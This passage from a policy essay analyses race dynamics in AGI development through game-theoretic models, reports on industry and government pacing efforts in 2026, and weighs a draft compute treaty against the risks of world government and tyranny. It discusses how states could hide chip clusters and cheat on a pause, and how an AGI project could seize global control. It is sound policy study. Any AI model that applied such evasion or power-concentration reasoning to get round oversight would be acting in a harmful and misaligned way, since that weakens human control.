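A few of the considerations left out favour haste. The 62 million people who die in a year leave behind parents, partners and children who may grieve for decades, whereas extinction would leave no one to grieve. Illness also harms survivors financially. According to the news agency UNB's report *World Health Statistics 2026*, a quarter of the world's population suffered financial hardship because of health costs, and in 2022 medical bills pushed 1.6 billion people into poverty or further into it. Cheap, effective cures would spare many of these people, and each year of delay would leave them paying for longer.

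## Why developers and states do not slow down together

A world government could decide whether to delay AGI by a year by weighing the lives lost to waiting against how much the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Today, each company or country controls only its own pace. One that waits alone still faces the danger from everyone else's systems, and it may also lose the race. They can therefore all keep going even if each would prefer that everyone slow down.

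### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers can each race to build AGI or wait. If both wait, each gets 0, which leaves out the people who die in the meantime. If either builds AGI, there is some risk of a catastrophe, worth −90 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The set-up follows *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, but the numbers are only an illustration. Each developer can expect the following payoffs:

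| Own choice | Rival waits, 5% risk | Rival races, 5% risk | Rival waits, 20% risk | Rival races, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Race | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At a 5 per cent risk, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, racing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, and waiting is worth nothing. If the rival races, racing reduces the expected loss from 14 to 4.5. Both developers therefore race, and each has an expected loss of 4.5, although they would have done better if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

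At a 20 per cent risk, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it is sure the rival will wait, it prefers to wait too, because winning is no longer worth the danger. If it expects the rival to race, it still prefers to race, because the catastrophe threatens it either way and racing gives it a chance of winning. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and may settle for rabbits if they doubt each other.

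The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk rises above W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad the catastrophe would be. Here that is 10/100, or 10 per cent. The formula applies Bostrom's go/no-go test to a developer's own prize. A leader with 40 years left to live who expected winning to add another 1,360 would race against a waiting rival at any risk below 97 per cent. A commenter on the post suggested that real leaders might reason this way.

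According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The post concludes that by the company heads' own estimates, an agreement to stop should be possible. That is right in principle, but near the limit it would take extraordinary trust. If q is the risk, waiting is the better choice only when the chance that the rival will also wait is above

(1 − q)W / qD.

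This minimum falls as the risk rises, from 81 per cent when the risk is 12 per cent to 44 per cent at 20 per cent and 11 per cent at 50 per cent. One sceptic can also start a race. If one developer believes the risk is 5 per cent and the other believes it is 20 per cent, the sceptic will race whatever the other does, and the other, knowing this, will race too.

### Why the remedies differ

In a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival has stopped does not help, because a developer gains most by racing while its rival waits. The payoffs have to change. At a 5 per cent risk, a fine of more than 5 would make a developer willing to wait if its rival also waited, and a fine of more than 9.5 would make waiting the best choice whatever the rival did. A credible promise to share the prize, or evidence that the risk is higher than the developers believed, could also work.

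In an assurance game, fines are unnecessary if each side can see that the other has stopped. Inspections and a common starting date may be enough. Punishing violations would still help nervous developers trust the agreement.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma even for people who take catastrophic risk seriously, so the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate. In the game above, this is true only when the risk is below 10 per cent. But the paper also describes how people might misjudge their own interests. They see falling behind as certain and immediate, and a catastrophe as uncertain and distant, so they try hardest to avoid falling behind. An executive who thinks this way may race at a 20 per cent risk even against a rival that has stopped.

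### More teams, more hostility and more information

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' hostility to one another. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

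When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The next table applies all three formulas with μ = 2, which means that the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

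| Teams and hostility | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win. A team's carelessness harms its own project only if it wins, so each team has less reason to be careful. Teams that are hostile to each other accept more danger to stop a rival from winning. Information about rivals' progress is also harmful, because a leader who knows that the next team is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

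Extra teams can, however, make the outcome slightly safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge in most situations.

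A more recent model supports their worry about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The firms in the prisoner's dilemma above also race at a loss, because each loses 4.5 by racing but would lose 14 by letting its rival race alone.

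In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The paper finds that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' paper choose their precautions once, but AI companies release a new model every few months and can respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could permanently end both firms'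 profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. The paper summarises this as a single hazard rate and compares it with two limits.

| Hazard rate from racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both firms race, and lasting joint restraint is impossible |
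| Between the two limits | Either a race or joint restraint |
| Above (1 − g)α | Joint restraint is stable, and racing whatever the rival does is not |

The lower limit comes from comparing a race with joint restraint. When both firms race, each one's progress cancels part of the other's gain, so racing raises their profits only at the rate α − β. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. A firm that slows down alone gives up the full α, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile.

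In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard rate of 0.9 falls between them. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing. If two evenly matched firms slowed down together, each would earn 0.4, about 16 per cent more than by racing, but neither would slow down alone if it expected the other to keep racing.

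Two firms can both hold to the safe pace without a government if each does so as long as the other does, and races forever once the other speeds up. Faster safety research makes this easier. If g were 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

Secrecy makes it harder for developers to slow down together. Companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them, so a firm could speed up unnoticed and have a lasting lead by the time its rival responded. At intermediate levels of danger, joint restraint can survive only if rivals can respond quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators could help them do so by reporting on internal models.

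This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about rivals was dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, so it can use the information to decide how many precautions to drop but not to deter anyone. That model would be the better guide if AGI came in one sudden jump, while the newer one fits better if progress continues through many generations of AI systems, as it has so far. However, the newer model assumes that both firms know how dangerous racing is, and real companies disagree about this.

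### How much competition speeds up development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster laboratories would go if they competed than if they followed a common rule. It uses the same hypothetical period as Gan's work on safety research, from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts.

| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
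|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, if arriving early did not help win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

Each laboratory compares the danger that another month's delay would remove with what the month would cost it. Under a common rule, the only cost is that profits arrive a month later, so the laboratories accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate of 0.0025. For N racing laboratories, the minimum is

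N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three laboratories, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The term N × r is larger than r because each laboratory ignores two thirds of the danger it creates. Everything else comes from competition for the prize.

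Gan also calculates that if only one laboratory chose to slow to the common pace, its two rivals would cut the share of their computing power that they spend on capabilities from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, only about a quarter of the reduction from applying the rule to everyone. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

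These results depend on the assumptions more than they appear to. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would choose to race at the speed the AI Futures Project had imagined. The model is therefore not evidence that commercial competition is why real companies hurry. The 69-month schedule would cut capabilities research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is almost a ban. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average.

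In Gan's model, each laboratory also chooses one pace for the whole period, so it cannot threaten to speed up if a rival cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do make that threat, which is one reason voluntary restraint can succeed in their model but fails in Gan's.

One of Gan's alternatives to a common rule is for every laboratory to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. Gan admits that real open-source releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals could use them too.

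### What the companies did after Amodei's call

The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in June that AI had produced "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement in favour of pacing, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

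Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the access Amodei had proposed. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold at the time while the company added safeguards. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward". In July he had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

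Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about the danger Amodei had described, because companies can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Outlook India also noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

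Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked for antitrust waivers. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before they started making AI safer.

Altman is right about evaluators and published standards, which each company can adopt separately. A joint limit on speed is harder. According to Gan, the US Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and joint standards against any harm to competition, so a safety agreement is not automatically illegal. But companies would take a legal risk by making the kind of agreement that reduces danger most in Gan's model.

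### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and to put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems.

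The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, though its text says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later. Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Amodei was more positive, and said the accord encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to those he had proposed for evaluators.

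Gan's model suggests that if the audits led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would not fall further because the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by racing faster. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to 4 per cent. A reduction of 21 percentage points would still be very valuable, but the accord does not require companies to devote that much computing power to safety.

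### Talks between governments

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. According to Alberto, the Chinese reaction was that it came from a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times* added that the proposal's purpose was to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of global AI governance. China had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement while keeping its export controls on chips.

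After a summit in September, the United States nevertheless announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

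A wider group did little better. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

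### Which game the record resembles

The companies' statements fit both games. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask everyone to slow down and would support a law that bound all of them, because it too prefers joint restraint to a race. A company would act differently in the two games only once it was sure its rivals had stopped, and none has been in that position.

The companies' actions are slightly better evidence. OpenAI paused its training run and Anthropic delayed one by at least six weeks, and neither waited for proof that the other would do the same. But these pauses were short, and a company may delay a model because the model misbehaves too badly to sell. Anthropic also released new frontier models in November. The companies may be in an assurance game in which none has yet assured the others that it will slow down, but only a much longer and more expensive pause would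 show that.

The US government has behaved more like a player that expects to win. In the two-developer game, suppose the leading country has an 80 per cent chance of winning. At a 5 per cent risk, a race is worth

0.95 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) − 0.05 × 90 = 1.2

to the leader, which is better than the 0 it would get if both countries waited. The forum post calls this a deadlock. Inspections cannot solve it, because the leader would reject even an agreement that it knew its rival would keep. It would change its mind if it came to believe that the risk was above about 6 per cent, or that its chance of winning was much lower.

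Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" is what you would expect from the leader of a country that is ahead. A country that is behind should be more willing to stop the race, unless stopping would make its disadvantage permanent. China had reason to fear that Amodei's plan would do this, so its rejection of the plan doesn't show that it would reject every slowdown.

If this reading is right, the two races need different remedies. Companies need a way to check on one another and legal permission to act together. The governments first need to agree that the danger is large enough to make a deal worthwhile. The vague promises from Shenzhen committed neither government to anything, but the incident channel could help them agree, because a serious accident that one reported to the other might raise both countries' estimates of the risk.

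### The argument that an authoritarian state must not win

Many people in the industry think the United States should race regardless of what China says. Amodei wants to slow down, but he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The investor Marc Andreessen, arguing against AI safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A government with superintelligence might be able to suppress dissent at home and dominate other countries permanently. An authoritarian government might also hide its failures, which would make accidents more likely.

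Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a treaty would be too unstable to prevent this. Being a few months behind could mean being left behind forever, so each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the forum post, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if attacked. Ash argues that if a rival secretly builds AGI and keeps control of it, it is too late to retaliate. He concludes that the two sides could deter each other only if the chance of catastrophe were well over 50 per cent.

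One reply is that the companies profit from this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the companies have promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Their profit is a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Fear of losing doesn't make it worthwhile to race against a rival that has really stopped. Suppose a country values losing to an authoritarian state at −45 instead of −10, which makes it half as bad as the catastrophe. At a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, the country would then have to be 69 per cent sure that its rival was waiting before it would wait too, up from 44 per cent. If losing were as bad as the catastrophe, it would have to be 80 per cent sure. In either case, a country that was completely sure would wait, because its rival's victory would no longer be a danger.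 A country that fears losing therefore has good reason to insist on strict inspections, but little reason to reject an agreement that its rival would demonstrably keep.

The question is much harder to answer when the rival will not stop. Racing is the better choice in the game if it doesn't add to the risk, but two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one. If the rival working alone would create a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe and a race would raise this to 20 per cent, joining the race is worthwhile only if losing would be worse than about −17, or nearly a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects losing to lead to a permanent worldwide dictatorship would easily accept that it is that bad. One of the post's commenters would be less sure, because they think most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce a very good future in the long run.

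A country that is ahead can also use some of its lead to be more careful without letting its rival win. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing could give American companies more time for safety without giving up their country's lead. But if the rival continued at full speed, a six-month lead would allow at most six months of extra caution. The year or two Amodei hopes for would need either a longer lead or the rival's agreement.

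## Whether an authority able to enforce a slowdown could be trusted

A country that fears losing the race to AGI will stop only if it trusts the inspections, so someone needs the power to carry them out and deal with countries that cheat. A treaty on computer chips could provide some of that power without otherwise changing governments, while a world government could provide all of it. Either way, the people with that power might abuse it or refuse to give it up.

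### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computer operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as medical AI.

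Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them where inspectors could watch them. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to break the ban with a cluster just under the limit.

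The treaty would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did. Members would therefore pressure any country that tried to build superintelligence, even one that had never joined. They would normally start with sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters during that year.

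Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is one such step.

### What inspectors can see

A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 might be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of those chips.

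Inspectors might never find a site with 1,000 chips, which is a serious problem. At the efficiency the draft assumes, 1,000 hidden H100s could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or 30 times the amount the treaty bans. The draft relies on informers to reveal sites that inspectors miss, and members would offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project.

Inspectors also have to find out how known clusters are being used. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so slow network cables would let owners run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work and check that the results match. Secure chips that reported on their own use could eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

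It is much harder to tell whether people are using a permitted model to answer customers' questions or to design its successor. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think this was urgent, because it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A treaty signed now would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would require more invasive measures, according to the draft.

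The inspection rules also have a loophole. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Their spies would still watch each other, and a refusal would look suspicious.

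### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, close to the one Carlsmith uses, that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by two thirds every year. If this progress continued in secret for two years, a training run that now takes 16 H100 chips two years would take them less than three months. The treaty would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to fewer than two to protect as well as it does now. After a little over eight years, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

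The draft would therefore ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people and track where they work. A few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

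Counting chips in data centres intrudes on very few people. Checking what thousands of scientists are working on, and punishing them for publishing or teaching prohibited material, is far more intrusive. A ban lasting decades would require these measures, though a short pause might not.

### Why a cheater needs less time as the pause goes on

Even if nobody improves an algorithm, chips accumulate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which a leading country and a follower stop improving their AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats on the first day and the leader does nothing, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its original lag because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research advances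 at a constant speed a, the time it needs is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ,

where G is the gap between the two countries and δ is the share of it that copying closes each month. In the full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its computing power grows. A country that cheats later in the pause therefore catches up sooner, although the visible gap has not changed.

To deter cheating, inspectors need a good enough chance of discovering it before the cheater catches up. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A cheater whom inspectors catch in time ends up in a race. If the chance of this is q, cheating is worth

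3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q,

which is no better than keeping the agreement once q reaches 32 per cent. As the time available shrinks, inspections must become more intensive, and so more expensive, to keep q at that level. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its whole gain from avoiding a race.

| Months into the pause | Time a cheater needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection to each country |
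|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

In Gan's example, the agreement's burden passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, so the countries have to review the agreement before then. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. MIRI's draft schedules its first review conference after three years. Its technical body could tighten the limits sooner, but in Gan's example the burden would outweigh the benefits long before the conference met.

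Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would make cooperation safer and move the limit from month 18.9 to 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind, and the two countries could not make an agreement at the original cost of inspections.

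These dates are very sensitive to the model's assumptions, and Gan made up the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than start one. Its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk is 25 per cent, the agreement works for about three days. Gan also treats being overtaken as a defeat, although in the same model a leader that waited out a 36-month pause would still be the first to surpass the top human experts.

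Deterrence is also weak protection, because a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of not being caught. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much inspection as either country would pay for.

The finding that cheating gets easier if computing power grows during a pause is more reliable than the dates. The obvious remedy is to stop that growth. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, though this would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

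### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Under any treaty, countries can cheat or leave, and individuals can break the law. Bostrom made the best-known argument for stronger government powers in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. A black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation. According to Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, nuclear weapons were only a grey ball because they were hard to make, but would have been a black one if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and electricity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments become extraordinarily good at preventing crimes or at acting together.

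At present, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can make countries cooperate when defecting serves their vital interests. In a passage reprinted in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, Bostrom concludes that there is a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other reasons can outweigh it. According to The Next Web (2019), he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he doesn't assert that it is true.

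In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making it steadily easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warns that relying too much on governance is dangerous.

Superintelligence would be a black ball if it was likely to cause a catastrophe and anybody could build it at home. Hanson's doubt is less convincing here, because the computing power needed to train a given model has been falling quickly. But this supports permanent policing only if nobody ever learns to make superintelligence safe, because safe systems could help defend people against dangerous ones. Bostrom's argument also shows only that stronger policing would reduce one kind of danger, and a government would have to weigh that benefit against the dangers of the policing itself.

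### A world government that nobody planned

A world government might also come about because nobody slowed down. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could turn into one. The project would have to decide whose instructions its AI should follow, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other country without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It could then decide how to run the world, or whether to give the power back. A private company is the type of project least likely to get this far, because its government could take it over first.

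Forethought argues that this possibility is a reason for an AGI project to be run by governments rather than a company, and by several governments rather than one, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also argues that these governments should be democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, but only 31 per cent did in the countries most likely to join such a project.

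The arrangement should also be temporary, with a binding promise to renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite organisation Intelsat once agreed to do. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, partly because a country that could create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone else. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would not threaten their independence. Without these, they might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack.

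Forethought calls these views weakly held and does not recommend creating a world government. Other considerations, such as enforcement, might outweigh the features it favours. MIRI's draft gives China half the votes on the council because China would otherwise keep building. A coalition of democracies might be less likely to become a tyranny, but it could stop China only through a separate deal or by force.

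Forethought also thinks that including the rest of the world would matter much less than avoiding a dictatorship. Moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. That may be a reasonable way to think about the variety of views a government takes into account, but billions of people would still have no vote on a project that could kill them.

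### Tyranny and uncorrected mistakes

Dictators sometimes fall because they lose a war, because foreigners help their opponents, or because their subjects can see that people live better elsewhere. None of this could happen to a world government, and its dissidents would have nowhere to flee. It might not need many loyal police officers if AI could watch everyone. Such a tyranny could last indefinitely, and would then be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survived.

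This danger shortens the best delay. On the earlier assumptions about research and background risk, a government that cared only about humanity's survival would wait 29 years if the launch risk started at 20 per cent. Now suppose that the authority enforcing the delay might also become a permanent tyranny, which the government considers as bad as extinction. If the chance of this is 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait falls to about 22 years. At 0.5 per cent it is 12 years, and at 2 per cent it is less than two. (These figures assume that a successful launch would end the danger of tyranny. If a tyrant controlled the AI, it would do the opposite.)

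A world government could also do great harm by honest mistake. On the same assumptions about research, if it ignored later generations and thought the launch risk was 50 per cent when it was really 20, it would wait almost nine years too long. More than 500 million people would die in those years, and AGI might have saved many of them. If there were several independent governments, one might notice the mistake and launch. But if the risk really was 50 per cent, the country with the most optimistic scientists would launch first, and its rivals might not survive to correct its mistake.

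Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but they think the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they expect perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also note that American regulators already station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. This is a good precedent for inspecting data centres but a poor one for monitoring scientists.

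### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some depend on the world being divided into many countries. Work might move to less scrupulous places or go underground. An exemption for national security might push AI into the military, where the public could see less of it and officers might use it to stage a coup. Campaigners who stress how powerful the technology is might prompt governments to compete harder, and accusations of cheating might start a conflict.

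Other items on the list could happen under any government. Companies might spend time on paperwork that made nobody safer. A recession might follow, and people who expected no growth might fight harder over what they had. The world would face the dangers of existing AI for longer, including some that better systems could reduce. Campaigning might drive a few people to violence, or provoke AI companies to play down the risks and sideline safety researchers. If governments ignored the warnings and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to them.

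A world authority would worsen two of the dangers Bostrom describes. The system for enforcing a pause could become totalitarian, and the pause could become permanent because development would not be continuing anywhere else.

Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, since this ends automatically when a rival catches up. A moratorium by one government could last too long, especially if it came from a mass movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He also sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

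He gives no probabilities for these dangers, and they could not all happen together. A pause too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to be strong enough to create a totalitarian state. An agreement limited to large data centres for a year or two would mainly risk being ineffective, while a strict worldwide ban would mainly risk lasting too long.

### Putting off the launch for ever

A pause could become permanent even if nobody wanted it to. Bostrom compares the authority to somebody who decides to go for a swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. People often care much more about an unpleasant experience now than about the same one later. Suppose the people running the authority give everything in the future half as much weight as the present. The danger of launching feels like a loss of 10 at the time, and the later benefits are worth 15. Launching today is worth (15 / 2)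 − 10 = −2.5, while launching next year is worth (15 − 10) / 2 = +2.5. They decide to launch next year, but a year later they make the same calculation and postpone it again.

Bostrom also worries that healthy rulers would always have their own reasons to wait, which could happen even if nobody were inconsistent. About 0.2 per cent of healthy 40-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is 27 years at that death rate, compared with about 11 at the world's. Rulers aged 40 would be 67 by then, but the lower rate would still apply if new 40-year-olds kept replacing them. In this example, selfish rulers more than double the wait but do not make it endless. The swimmer's reluctance is more dangerous because it could continue however safe AGI became.

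### Expiry dates, published conditions and divided powers

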